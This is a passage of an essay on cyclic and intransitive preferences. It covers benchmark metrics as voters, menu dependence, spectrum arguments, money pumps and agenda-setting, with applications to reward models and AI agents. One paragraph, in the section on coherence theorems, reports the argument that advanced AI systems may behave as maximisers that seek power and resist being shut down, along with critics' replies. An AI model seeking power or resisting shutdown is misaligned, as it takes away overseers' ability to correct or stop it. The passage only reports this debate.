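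With three options and three such rules, this procedure always drops the lowest-ranked rule. This is the same as reversing one majority in the running example, except that the judge must give a reason for the choice. Medina and colleagues stress that the reason must come from a norm outside the rules.

They trace the method to medieval commentators on the Talmud, who were trying to resolve a cycle in the rules for the order of sacrifices in the Jerusalem temple. They also note that the Talmud sometimes leaves a cycle unresolved on purpose, either because it causes no practical conflict or because it pushes the parties towards a compromise.

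### Performance metrics as voters

AI researchers face the same problem when they rank models on several measures. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated each performance metric as a voter and each language model as a candidate. They used data from HELM, an evaluation framework that reports several metrics for each model, on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The models are now old, but that makes no difference to the logic. These are the results for three of them on formal logic, where higher accuracy, shorter time and shorter output are better:

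| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. For each subject, they looked for cycles among any three models using every set of three metrics from a list of six, which included accuracy, running time, output length and measures of the model's confidence in its text. They ignored a metric for any pair of models whose scores on it were tied or nearly tied.

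The 51 of the 57 subjects counted as having cycles each needed only one. Six metrics form 20 sets of three, and the 22 models with full results form 1,540, so each subject had about 30,000 combinations in which a cycle could appear. The figure therefore shows that cycles exist in most subjects but gives little information about how common they are.

A second analysis gives a better idea of how often cycles occur. Gordienko and colleagues checked every combination of 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics in every subject. A majority vote among the metrics gave a transitive ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes.

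How often the majority ranking was transitive depended heavily on the choice of metrics. With three accuracy metrics, it was always transitive. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric (time or length), it was transitive in 99.94% of cases, and with one accuracy metric and both efficiency metrics, in 80.84%. The accuracy metrics nearly always agree, because they differ mainly in how much extra text or variation in formatting they allow around the right answer. Two of them can outvote an efficiency metric on almost every pair of models, which makes the overall ranking nearly the same as the accuracy ranking. Including a second accuracy metric can therefore remove a cycle without adding any information about the models.

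Cycles were more common in another collection of data, which compared seven classifiers on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and test time. Only 40 datasets gave a transitive ranking, but on 61 one classifier beat all the others, so there is often a winner even without a full ranking. If there is no winner, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it, and choosing from that group according to the needs of the application.

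### Would a weighted sum remove the cycle?

The obvious objection is that these cycles come from a poor method. A better one would score each option on every criterion, multiply each score by the importance of the criterion, and add up the results. For weights w and scores s,

V(A) = w₁s₁(A) + w₂s₂(A) + w₃s₃(A)

Each option then has a single total, and numbers cannot form a cycle.

The objection is right that counting criteria is crude. In the formal logic example, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its output is 0.17 bytes shorter, but hardly anyone would give up 25 percentage points of accuracy for those gains.

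Counting can also go wrong with only two options. Nurmi describes three advisors comparing two job applicants on research, teaching and funding. The first advisor prefers A on research and funding, the second prefers A on research and teaching, and the third prefers B on everything. Two of the three advisors favour A overall, but B has a majority on both teaching and funding. The winner depends on whether the employer first combines each advisor's criteria or the advisors' votes on each criterion. A developer who asks several annotators to judge responses on several criteria could run into the same problem.

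The usual reply is that a weighted sum requires a common scale and a rate for trading one criterion against another, and these may not exist. Suppose someone ignores output length and trades accuracy against time on the formal logic results. GPT-4 has the highest total if a tenth of a second is worth less than about 9.4 percentage points of accuracy, and Qwen1.5 has the highest total if it is worth more. A large enough weight on length would put GPT-3.5 first. Every set of weights removes the cycle, but the benchmark doesn't determine which weights to use. Gordienko and colleagues point out that criteria such as interpretability may have no meaningful scale of differences to average.

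Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the need for a common scale, but it violates independence, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. When Gordienko and colleagues added a model to a set of 15, at least one pair of the original models switched order by average rank in 44 of the 57 subjects.

In Baumann's more fundamental version of the reply, adding up a theory's simplicity and explanatory power requires treating both as amounts of a single thing, goodness. This assumes that only one thing ultimately matters, which value pluralism denies.

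This reply has a serious weakness. If two criteria have no common measure, the natural conclusion is that neither option is better overall. That would leave gaps in a person's preferences, whereas a cycle needs a preference between the options in every pair. Baumann believes that scientists can often weigh criteria against each other in particular cases. But if they can do so for D and E, for E and F, and for F and D, they are using some exchange rate between the criteria each time, and they need to explain why the three rates are inconsistent. Counting the criteria on which each option leads doesn't avoid the problem, because it treats any lead on one criterion as equal to any lead on another.

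The reply works better when an exchange rate between the criteria exists but people disagree about what it is. Users differ, for example, in how long they would wait for a more accurate answer. A developer who trains a model on several objectives at once has to choose weights for them. The resulting ranking will be transitive whatever the weights are, so its transitivity is no evidence that they are right.

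The legal cycles are the hardest to explain away with this objection. The writer's choices cycle because the law lets people sacrifice their own greater interest for a lesser one that they care about more, not because of a failure to compare manuscripts, burns and robberies. Katz and Sandroni point out that the law ranks these interests transitively, with physical safety above the bank's interest in not being robbed, and that interest above the manuscript. A legal system that always required the option with the highest weighted total would have no cycles, but it would forbid the writer to run into the fire.

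## Cycles from values that depend on what is being compared

Cycles can also arise because an option's value depends on what it is compared with. This is easy to confuse with menu dependence, a related effect in which adding a third option changes someone's choice between the first two.

### When a third option changes the choice

The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known examples of menu dependence. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

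*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses two of Sen's cases. In the first, a dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket, so the guest politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. In the second, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea instead of staying at home. If the acquaintance had also offered cocaine, the person would have stayed at home, because the offer reveals something about the acquaintance.

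Both people violate the standard consistency conditions for choice, but neither has cyclic preferences. The second person prefers tea to staying at home and staying at home to cocaine. If the only options were tea and cocaine, the person would presumably choose tea. The ranking tea, home, cocaine fits all three pairwise choices, and only the choice from all three options departs from it.

A preference cycle always involves menu dependence. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and picks A when all three are available. If B is withdrawn, they will pick C, so the presence of B affected their choice between A and C. The same happens whichever option they pick from the three. But menu dependence leads to a cycle only if an option's value changes from one *pair* to another, so the relevant norm or information has to come from the other option in the pair.

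### Menus that carry information

Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996), in *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences*, describe a case where this happens. A woman in a strange city eats at a different restaurant on each of three evenings:

| Evening | On offer | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | Salmon or steak | Salmon |
| Second | Frogs' legs or salmon | Frogs' legs |
| Third | Frogs' legs or steak | Steak |

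Her choices form a cycle, but her preferences are transitive. She likes a good steak best, then frogs' legs, then salmon, and a bad steak least. She takes frogs' legs on the menu as a sign of a good restaurant, so she trusts the steak on the third evening but not on the first.

The change in her beliefs can be very small. Suppose she values a good steak at 10, a bad one at 0, frogs' legs at 5.05 and salmon at 5. If she thinks the steak has a 49% chance of being good, its expected value is 4.9 and she orders salmon. If seeing frogs' legs on the menu raises her estimate to 51%, the steak's expected value is 5.1 and she prefers it to the frogs' legs.

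Kirchsteiger and Puppe prove a general version of this. In their model, the chooser is unsure of the quality of three options, so any of the six possible rankings could be right. The probabilities the chooser gives these rankings may depend on which pair is on offer. The chooser can follow almost any rule, provided it picks the better option whenever they are certain which one that is and always settles ties in the same way. For any such rule, some beliefs produce a cycle, even if the probabilities may differ between pairs by only an arbitrarily small amount. Under slightly stronger conditions on the rule, these beliefs fill a whole region of the space of possible beliefs, not just isolated points.

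The theorem doesn't imply that cycles will be common. If the woman valued a good steak at 20, she would order it in both restaurants despite the two-point change in probability. For someone who maximises expected value, a little information in the menu can create a cycle only among options that are nearly equal in value, where a wrong choice loses little value.

Kirchsteiger and Puppe mention a second interpretation, suggested by a referee. The probabilities can stand for the shares of a population who hold each ranking, with a different group of people facing each pair. This resembles RLHF data in which different annotators judge different pairs of responses. Even a slight difference between the groups can then produce a cycle.

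Annotators can also learn about a response from the one it is paired with. An annotator may find a medical answer complete when it appears beside a vaguer one. Another annotator, who sees the same answer beside one that warns about a drug interaction, learns that it left out something important.

### A spectrum of pains

The woman in the restaurants would have no cycle if she knew the quality of the steaks. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have made a stronger claim, that "better than" may be intransitive even when everyone knows all the facts. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, presents one of Rachels's examples as follows:

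- A is one year of excruciating agony.
- B is two years of pain slightly less intense than in A.
- C is four years of pain slightly less intense than in B.
- The series continues in the same way, doubling the duration each time, until Z, which is 2²⁵ (about 34 million) years of a mild pain such as a hangnail.

To many people, A seems better than B, B better than C, and so on down to Z. But Z also seems better than A, which completes a cycle of 26 options. One can make similar arguments without the enormous lifespan by spreading the pain over many people living at the same time.

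In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) reports asking thousands of people two questions. The first is whether they would choose a pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. The second is whether they would choose two years of torture or one extra mosquito bite a month throughout a life of any length. Temkin estimates that over 95% choose the shorter, more intense pain in the first case and over 95% choose the mosquito bites in the second. If the same people answered both questions, at least 90% of them gave both answers.

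Temkin explains the cycle by contrasting two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. Each outcome could then have a number for how good it is, so "better than" would have to be transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter can change depending on which alternative an outcome is compared with. For example, multiplying intensity by duration seems right when two pains are close in intensity, but wrong when one would ruin part of a life and the other would barely affect it, however long the milder pain lasts.

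Temkin once concluded that "better than" is not transitive, but now thinks that claim is too strong. The argument shows that three attractive principles conflict: transitivity, the judgement about neighbouring pains, and the judgement about the two extremes. People disagree about which to give up.

The philosopher John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. Temkin accepts that people can use the words that way. But if "A is better than B" means that there is most reason to rank A above B, given everything relevant to comparing the two, then whether "better than" is transitive depends on what those reasons are like.

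Giving up transitivity would undermine a common method of choosing. Temkin describes a buyer who narrows seven cars down to one in six comparisons, discarding the loser each time. If "better than" can form cycles, a car the buyer discarded early might be better than the final winner.

### Small steps that add up

The philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer (1990) uses even smaller steps. In Edward's version, from *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, a medical device applies an electric current to a patient at a level from 0 to 1,000. The patient can't feel the difference between one level and the next, and receives £10,000 for each move up. The patient therefore prefers level 1 to level 0, level 2 to level 1, and so on. But at level 1,000, with £10 million, the patient would prefer to give back all the money and return to level 0.

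Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve reply that the description is contradictory if no step makes a perceptible difference. The patient can tell level 1,000 from level 0, so there must be a lowest level that the patient can tell from 0. The step up to that level makes a perceptible difference, although the patient can detect it only by comparing both levels with 0. If the patient would pay more than £10 million to go back to 0, each step also costs the patient more than £10,000 on average.

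The spectrum of pains is harder to dismiss because its steps can be large enough to notice, but a mental shortcut may still explain people's judgements. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity* attributes the cycle partly to similarity-based decision-making, in which people give little weight to a dimension on which two options are similar. Neighbouring pains are similar in intensity, so people decide by duration. Fred made the same kind of judgement in the previous section when he ignored a $2 difference in the price of his lunch.

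A simple formula shows what happens when small differences always count. Let the badness of a pain be its intensity multiplied by t/(1 + t), where t is its duration in years. Longer pains are then worse, but each extra year matters less than the one before. Suppose intensity falls by 4 points at each step, from 101 for A to 1 for Z:

| Pain | Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 1 | 50.5 |
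| B | 97 | 2 | 64.7 |
| C | 93 | 4 | 74.4 |
| D | 89 | 8 | 79.1 |
| E | 85 | 16 | 80.0 |
| F | 81 | 32 | 78.5 |
| Z | 1 | 2²⁵ | 1.0 |

The formula matches most people's judgments about the first four steps and their judgment that Z is better than A. But under the formula, F is slightly better than E, and every later step is also an improvement.

Binmore and Voorhoeve compare spectrum arguments with Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles seems unable to catch a tortoise because he must complete infinitely many ever-shorter stages. Under the formula, for every pain there is a slightly milder one that would be worse if it lasted long enough. But like Achilles' stages, the reductions in intensity have to keep shrinking, so a series of them starting from A can never bring the intensity below 50.5. The claim that a slightly milder pain can always be worse is therefore compatible with transitivity, even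 if no amount of mild pain is as bad as A.

This does not settle the matter, because Rachels's series reaches a mild pain in only 25 steps. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes a version in which each pain lasts 100 times as long as the one before, so Z lasts 10⁵⁰ years. Anyone who accepts transitivity and prefers Z to A must reject at least one of the 25 steps. The formula contradicts 21 of them, including some that many people would want to keep.

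Nebel tentatively suggests that spectrum arguments are instances of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. Hájek and Rabinowicz argue that some options in a spectrum are only "almost better" than their neighbours. Unlike "better", "almost better" can form cycles. They compare the structure of the spectrum argument to a strengthened version of Condorcet's paradox.

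The comparison with Condorcet works for the pains too. Suppose there are 25 reasonable ways of weighing intensity against duration, and a different one of the 25 steps fails under each. Z is better than A under all 25, and any given step holds under 24 of them (96%). Each way of weighing is transitive, but the verdicts that hold under at least 24 of them form a cycle.

The same arithmetic limits what Temkin's survey can show. People agreed with a general statement about neighbouring pains but did not judge 25 particular pairs. If they had, about 96% of them might have accepted the statement for each pair even if nobody accepted it for all 25.

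### Defences of transitivity

Nebel argues that cycles of "better than" lead to something worse than a failure of transitivity. Take the spectrum from A to Z again, and add three years of ecstasy to every option. If three years is the wrong amount, adjust it until A is neutral overall, neither good nor bad. Now assume only that anything worse than something bad is also bad:

1. Some option early in the series, such as D, is bad overall, because it has far more pain than A and no more ecstasy.
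2. Each later option seems worse than the one before, so every option from D to Z is bad.
3. A seems worse than Z, so A is bad too. But A is neutral.

The argument does not rely on transitivity. In a version Nebel finds more compelling, the series starts with a year of agony and a vast amount of mild pleasure, and ends with three years of ecstasy and a vast amount of mild pain. Most defenders of cycles would call the first option bad and the last good, yet each step seems to make things worse.

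Someone who believes in such cycles could reject the assumption about badness. Temkin suggests a parallel with a series of heads, where each might have many more hairs than the last, spread slightly less evenly, and so be hairier, until one has a large bald spot and no longer counts as hairy. Nebel finds it hard to believe that the quantity of hair could matter to being hairier but not to being hairy. Rejecting the matching principle about goodness would also allow someone to have most reason to want one outcome and even more reason to prefer a second, yet no reason to want the second. The other option is to deny that anything is good or bad overall, but few people would deny that a year of agony is bad overall.

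Michael Huemer defends transitivity with an argument about combinations. Suppose that A is better than B, B than C, and C than A, and that none of them affects the value of the others. Replacing each item in a collection with a better one should improve the collection. Replacing B, C and A with A, B and C respectively should therefore produce a better collection, but the new collection contains the same three things. Someone who holds the Essentially Comparative View can resist this argument by denying that the three separate comparisons still apply once all three items are present.

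Nebel's argument is harder to answer, but it concerns which outcomes are better, and Nebel accepts that there is decent evidence that people often have nontransitive *preferences*. If Nebel is right, at least one judgement in a cycle about overall value must be wrong, but the argument does not show which one. A developer who breaks the cycle in the wrong place will remove a sound judgement and keep the mistaken one.

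### Describing the options more finely

Broome defends transitivity partly by explaining away many apparent cycles. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly.

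The cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two different options. Maurice's ranking is then:

home (having turned down Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (having turned down the mountains)

This ranking is transitive and seems to describe what he cares about more accurately than the cycle did.

The same method would remove *any* cycle, even that of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A for no reason. If "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" count as different options, and B and C are split in the same way, the three comparisons involve six options, each appearing only once. The preferences therefore cannot violate transitivity. Kirchsteiger and Puppe cite Paul Anand's observation that redescription can also make transitive preferences look cyclic. For example, someone who prefers hot soup to a sandwich and a sandwich to cold soup has transitive preferences,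 but an observer who calls both soups "soup" will see a cycle. Anand concludes that "transitivity is a matter of language, not of behaviour".

Transitivity therefore needs a rule about when two options are the same. Hudík notes in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic answer and rely on intuition. Broome proposes treating two options as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This makes transitivity a real requirement again, but someone first has to judge which differences can justify a preference. If avoiding cowardice can justify one, Maurice is rational. A critic who sees nothing cowardly about staying at home will treat his two ways of staying at home as one option and conclude that his preferences are cyclic.

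Bossert and Suzumura face the same choice in their treatment of the apple case. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu, such as the last apple, and require the guest to choose the best of what remains. They put almost no restriction on what the list may contain. An observer who wrote the list after seeing the guest's choices could forbid everything the guest did not choose, and any behaviour would then meet the requirement. The requirement can rule out behaviour only if the observer has independent grounds for believing that the guest follows the norm.

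An observer cannot solve the problem by choosing whichever description makes the behaviour transitive, because that assumes the transitivity that the test is meant to check. Kirchsteiger and Puppe add that, in practice, an experimenter usually has to define the options before seeing any choices, but the woman's two steaks might be physically identical and differ only in what she believes about them.

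Redescription also works better for some cycles than others. Maurice's cowardice, if it is real, is part of what happens when he stays at home. A year of agony seems much less likely to differ for the person suffering it depending on whether the alternative was B or Z. Someone who wants to remove the cycle of pains will probably have to reject one of the judgements instead.

### States of the world or whole histories

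The same dilemma arises over whether preferences concern states of the world or its whole history. Take someone who eats at café A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday, then starts again, paying a bus fare each day. If the options are cafés, this person seems to prefer each café to the previous one and to keep paying fares only to end up back at A. If the options are complete histories, they may enjoy variety and think it worth the fares, and their preferences can be transitive.

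One objection to using complete histories is that almost any behaviour then becomes rational, since whatever a person does produces some history that they might prefer. Another is that people don't have ready-made preferences between complete histories, and instead work them out from their judgements of particular events. The money pump argument against cyclic preferences also works only if the options stay the same from one trade to the next.

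The usual reply is to group together histories that differ only in ways the person does not care about. For example, the options might be where the person has lunch next Tuesday and how much money they have, with everything else the same. If they still prefer option B to A, C to B and A to C, a taste for variety cannot explain the cycle. But this works only if the person is indifferent to everything the grouping leaves out, including which offers they turned down along the way. Deciding that such things do not matter is the same kind of judgement Broome's rule requires.

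A developer makes this judgement when deciding what a reward model will score. A model that scores a prompt with a single response has to give that response the same score whatever the annotator saw beside it. This is often reasonable, because most users will see only one response, and a preference that exists only because two responses appeared together, such as a liking for the longer one, is weak evidence of what those users want. But a comparison can also give the annotator information that still matters when the user sees one response alone. If an annotator learned from response B that A lacks an important warning, A will lack it for the user too, so the developer should make sure that annotators comparing A with C also know about the omission.

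An AI agent can be in Maurice's position, because the options it turns down may partly determine which act it performs. Staying silent when it could have warned someone of a danger is a different act from staying silent when the only alternative was to repeat a rumour. A method that scores "stay silent" without recording the alternatives treats both as the same option, and may wrongly count a sensible pair of choices as part of a cycle.

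## Whether cyclic preferences make an agent exploitable

The best-known argument for removing cycles is the money pump, a series of trades that is certain to leave an agent with cyclic preferences worse off. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In one retelling, a university dean offers a candidate three posts that differ in rank and salary. The candidate pays a small bribe for each move to a post they prefer and eventually returns to the first one.

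### The basic pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and each preference is strong enough to outweigh a one-dollar fee. It starts with A.

| Offer, for $1 | Preference it appeals to | Agent then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A | C over A | C | $1 |
| B in exchange for C | B over C | B | $2 |
| A in exchange for B | A over B | A | $3 |

The agent has A again and is $3 poorer, and the exploiter can start another round.

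The argument is powerful because it does not depend on anyone else's view of what the agent should want. The agent prefers having more money, and it ends up with less than if it had refused every offer. The same argument works if the agent gives up something else it cares about instead of money. It also does not matter that such exploiters are rare if, as Gustafsson (2022) assumes in *Money-Pump Arguments*, preferences that would force an irrational choice in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

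### Pumps that work despite foresight

An agent that knows the three offers in advance can avoid the loss by backward induction, working out what it would do at the last offer and reasoning back to the first. If it held B at the third offer, it would pay for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A and $3 poorer, while refusing would leave it with C and $1 poorer. It prefers C, so it would refuse. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between keeping A and buying C for $1. It buys C, which it prefers to A, and stops there.

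Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes a pump that exploits such agents. In a simplified version, the exploiter makes three offers in all, repeats any offer the agent refuses, and charges a fee only for the swap back to A. Refusing to give up C no longer helps, because the exploiter will offer B again and the agent will accept. The agent foresees that any early refusal will leave it with B. It prefers A to B even after paying the fee, so it makes all three trades.

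This pump requires the agent to trust its own future rationality even after making an irrational choice, which gives it some reason to doubt itself. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this weakness with three offers, each of which ends the series if the agent accepts. The agent starts with A. The table is easiest to follow from the bottom row up.

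| Offer | What the agent is really choosing between | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First: pay $1 to keep A | A less $1, or B at the next offer | Pay |
| Second: swap A for B | B, or C at the next offer | Swap |
| Third: swap A for C | C, or A | Swap |

The agent pays a dollar at the first offer to keep A, though it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. The exploiter never has to hand over B or C.

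The agent now has to trust itself only at points it can reach without choosing irrationally. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. The agent would then still trust itself at the second offer, where refusing would leave it with C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B, which the agent likes less than A minus a dollar. So refusing the first offer was not rational after all.

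The same design works for a cycle of any length. If one-cent differences in price never change the agent's preferences, a longer series of offers can lead it to pay more than $1,000,000 at the start. That series contains about 100 million offers, and the agent knows all of them in advance, so the result is not a realistic prediction of anyone's losses. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) have since built a money pump that exploits people who avoid bets with unknown odds, again without assuming that rational agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

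Gustafsson lists the assumptions behind the argument, and each gives a critic somewhere to object:

| Assumption | A possible objection |
|---|---|
| It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free | The agent could not have kept A, because it could not control its later choices |
| A strict preference outweighs some small cost | The agent might prefer never to pay for a trade |
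| Only the options still open matter to a choice | The agent might stick to an earlier plan |
| The agent uses backward induction | It might follow a different rule |
| The series of offers is possible | Some options may exist only in one pairing, like Maurice's cowardly stay at home |
| Preferences that would fail in one possible situation are irrational in all | The situation may never arise |

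Gustafsson answers the first objection by arguing that the agent can't control its later choices *because* its preferences are cyclic. The objections about plans and decision rules have produced the longest debates.

### Following a rule or sticking to a plan

In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2017), the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposes a rule that Gustafsson calls self-regulation. Before each choice, the agent works out which of the available outcomes it would accept if it could choose among them directly. Where possible, it then avoids any option that might lead to an outcome outside that group. An agent choosing directly among A, B, C and "A less $1" would never pick the last, because it prefers A. It therefore refuses to pay at the first offer.

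Gustafsson replies with a pump that uses a lottery. The agent holds a ticket that will give it A, B or C with equal chances. It knows that after the draw, the exploiter will offer to replace A with C, B with A, or C with B for $2, and that it will accept. These swaps would leave it with the same chances and $2 less, so when the exploiter offers to cancel them for $1, the agent pays. Self-regulation doesn't help, because paying and refusing both lead to outcomes the agent would not have chosen directly.

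Ahmed also argues that self-regulating agents avoid exploitation even if they are irrational. Gustafsson dismisses this as irrelevant to whether cycles are irrational, which is fair in a debate about rationality. But a developer has more reason to care whether an agent wastes a customer's money than whether it is irrational. For the developer, the lottery is the more serious reply because it shows that the rule does not stop every loss.

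A simpler defence is to make a plan and keep to it. An agent that decides at the start to refuse all three offers, and does so, keeps A for free. Gustafsson objects that at the third offer the agent prefers C to A, all things considered, so refusing C is irrational. If the agent changes its preferences to match the plan, it has given up the cycle, which is what the argument is meant to show it should do. If it cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it is giving weight to a past decision that may no longer serve a purpose. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines six versions of this defence and rejects them all.

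Rabinowicz accepts that an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation by sticking to its plans. He does not think that rationality requires sticking to plans, but he questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that Gustafsson's reasoning seems to assume an agent with no memory. Strictly, the reasoning assumes only that the agent's memories of options it has lost don't affect what it is rational to choose.

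Developers can build an agent that keeps to its plans without settling this dispute. But to protect itself, the agent has to turn down C even though it prefers C to A, so its behaviour no longer reflects all three of its preferences.

### Coherence theorems and incomplete preferences

Some writers on AI safety use the money pump to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). They argue that advanced AI systems would avoid such strategies and will therefore behave like maximisers. Many of these writers add that maximisers are likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

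Critics reply that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions, including transitivity, but it isn't about exploitation. The "Dutch book" results concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, is about avoiding strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes transitive preferences.

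These critics accept that money pump arguments exist, but say they rest on assumptions that may be false, so their conclusions are not theorems. They also distinguish between showing that an agent *ought* to have certain preferences and showing that advanced AI systems *will* have them. Some defenders answer that an agent with circular preferences can waste resources even when no one is exploiting it. An AI travel agent that kept changing a booking from flight A to C to B and back to A would pay the airline's fee each time. Others doubt that AI systems will face the pressure from exploiters that may have made people partly coherent.

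The dispute is mostly about incomplete preferences, which are different from cyclic ones. A person's preferences are incomplete when they neither prefer one of two options nor are indifferent between them. For example, someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if the egg comes with a dollar. In that case they are not indifferent, because if they valued the two equally, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg.

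A gap can also lead to a loss. Someone holding the egg might swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg less a dollar. But they can avoid the second trade by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they know all the offers in advance and their strict preferences are transitive, this policy protects them without requiring them to choose against a preference.

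Gustafsson objects that once the egg is gone, the agent's chance to have kept it is a sunk cost, so taking the egg minus a dollar would not be irrational. But this shows at most that the agent is permitted to abandon the policy. An AI system could keep following it without doing worse by its own standards.

An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down, but only if it acts against one of its preferences. In the pump designed by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, this policy does not settle the first offer, because the agent has not yet turned anything down. If the agent refuses to pay the dollar, the policy requires it to refuse B, which is worse than A less a dollar, and then C, which is worse than B. The agent keeps A without paying, but it has chosen A over C despite preferring C. Gustafsson notes that the pumps against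 cycles do not assume complete preferences. The case against cycles therefore holds even if the critics are right that there are no coherence theorems and that incomplete preferences are harmless.

### Groups and the order of votes

A group that acts on majority preferences can be exploited by the same money pump, even if none of its members has cyclic preferences. Suppose the annotators in the running example jointly own A, and each trade costs every member a dollar, which is too little to change anyone's vote. They would vote 60–40 to swap A for C, 75–25 to swap C for B, and 65–35 to swap B for A. They would then own A again, and every member would be $3 poorer, having paid even for the trades they voted against.

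Groups also have a problem that requires no payments. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order can choose the result:

| First vote | Winner then faces | Result if people vote for what they prefer | Result if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | A | A | C |
| C or A | B | B | A |
| A or B | C | C | B |

In the first row, B beats C and then loses to A. Voters who look ahead see that if B wins the first round, A will win the second, but if C wins the first, it will go on to beat A. The 60% who prefer C to A therefore vote for C in the first round. Foresight changes the result in every row, but someone who knows how people will vote can still get any of the three options.

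Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result in 1976. Suppose policies are points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as health spending and defence spending, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own ideal. Unless some policy can survive a vote against every alternative, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

For example, three people are choosing a site for a clinic by majority vote, and an organiser chooses the proposals. The three people's favourite sites form a triangle with sides of 2 km. A site and its mirror image across the line through two of these favourites are the same distance from each favourite, so those two people will both vote to move the clinic to a point just short of the mirror image. The organiser can then do the same with the second pair and the third. Starting at the centre of the triangle, going through all three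 pairs twice moves the clinic almost 6 km, and further rounds move it as far away as the organiser likes. From far enough away, all three people will vote for any site the organiser wants.

The theorem assumes that an organiser can make unlimited proposals and that voters never look ahead. Real assemblies limit how many proposals are made and who may make them, so the theorem does not mean that their decisions will keep changing forever. AI developers are closer to the organiser's position when they use a knockout tournament to pick the best of many responses. If the judge's preferences contain a cycle among the leading responses, how the responses are paired can decide which one wins. Comparing every pair would reveal the cycle that a knockout misses.

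### A cycle as indecision

Money pumps and agendas both need a sequence of choices. Sandmann (2023), in *Irrationality and Indecision*, looks at what is wrong with a preference cycle when there is only one choice. Sophie, a student, must choose a major. She prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She will choose only once, so nobody can lead her round the cycle.

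Sophie still has a problem if she wants to justify her choice to herself. A modest standard would be to choose a subject only if no other available subject is better. None of the three meets this standard. She could compare only two and pick the better one, but that would ignore a third she considers relevant. Sandmann concludes that a cycle can be a sign of indecision.

Sophie's indecision may be temporary. She might discover that she prefers mathematics to all three, or learn that a philosophy degree includes courses on quantum theory and come to prefer it to physics. She might also lower her standard, or pick a subject at random, though a random choice wouldn't give her the justification she was looking for. If none of these satisfies her, she is what Sandmann calls solidly undecided.

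Her difficulty would be different if she were indifferent between the subjects, because she could then justify choosing any of them. If she could not compare them, her preferences would not rule any of them out. Her cyclic preferences rule out every subject, because for each one there is another she prefers.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes may have had a similar idea in 1955. Gustafsson notes that their example can be read as showing only that the candidate would regret whichever post they took. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, considers an argument of this kind and the objection that someone's pairwise preferences need not determine what they prefer when all three options are available. Sophie could use that objection to escape her impasse, but she would need a reason beyond her pairwise preferences for choosing among the three.

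Sandmann's reading is compatible with the charge of irrationality, since the same person can be both undecided and exploitable. But Sophie's indecision gives her a reason to find out what is causing the cycle, whereas the money pump gives her a reason to get rid of it. An AI assistant answering a single question is often in her position. If its criteria favour A over B, B over C and C over A, telling the user what each answer does well may be more honest than presenting one as the best.

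### Actions and records

All the money pumps in this section require an agent, or a group acting as one, that makes a series of choices and pays for them. A dataset of comparisons doesn't own anything or accept offers, so it cannot be exploited this way. Reversing one of the majorities in the running example would make the data less accurate, even if trading on those majorities would be dangerous.

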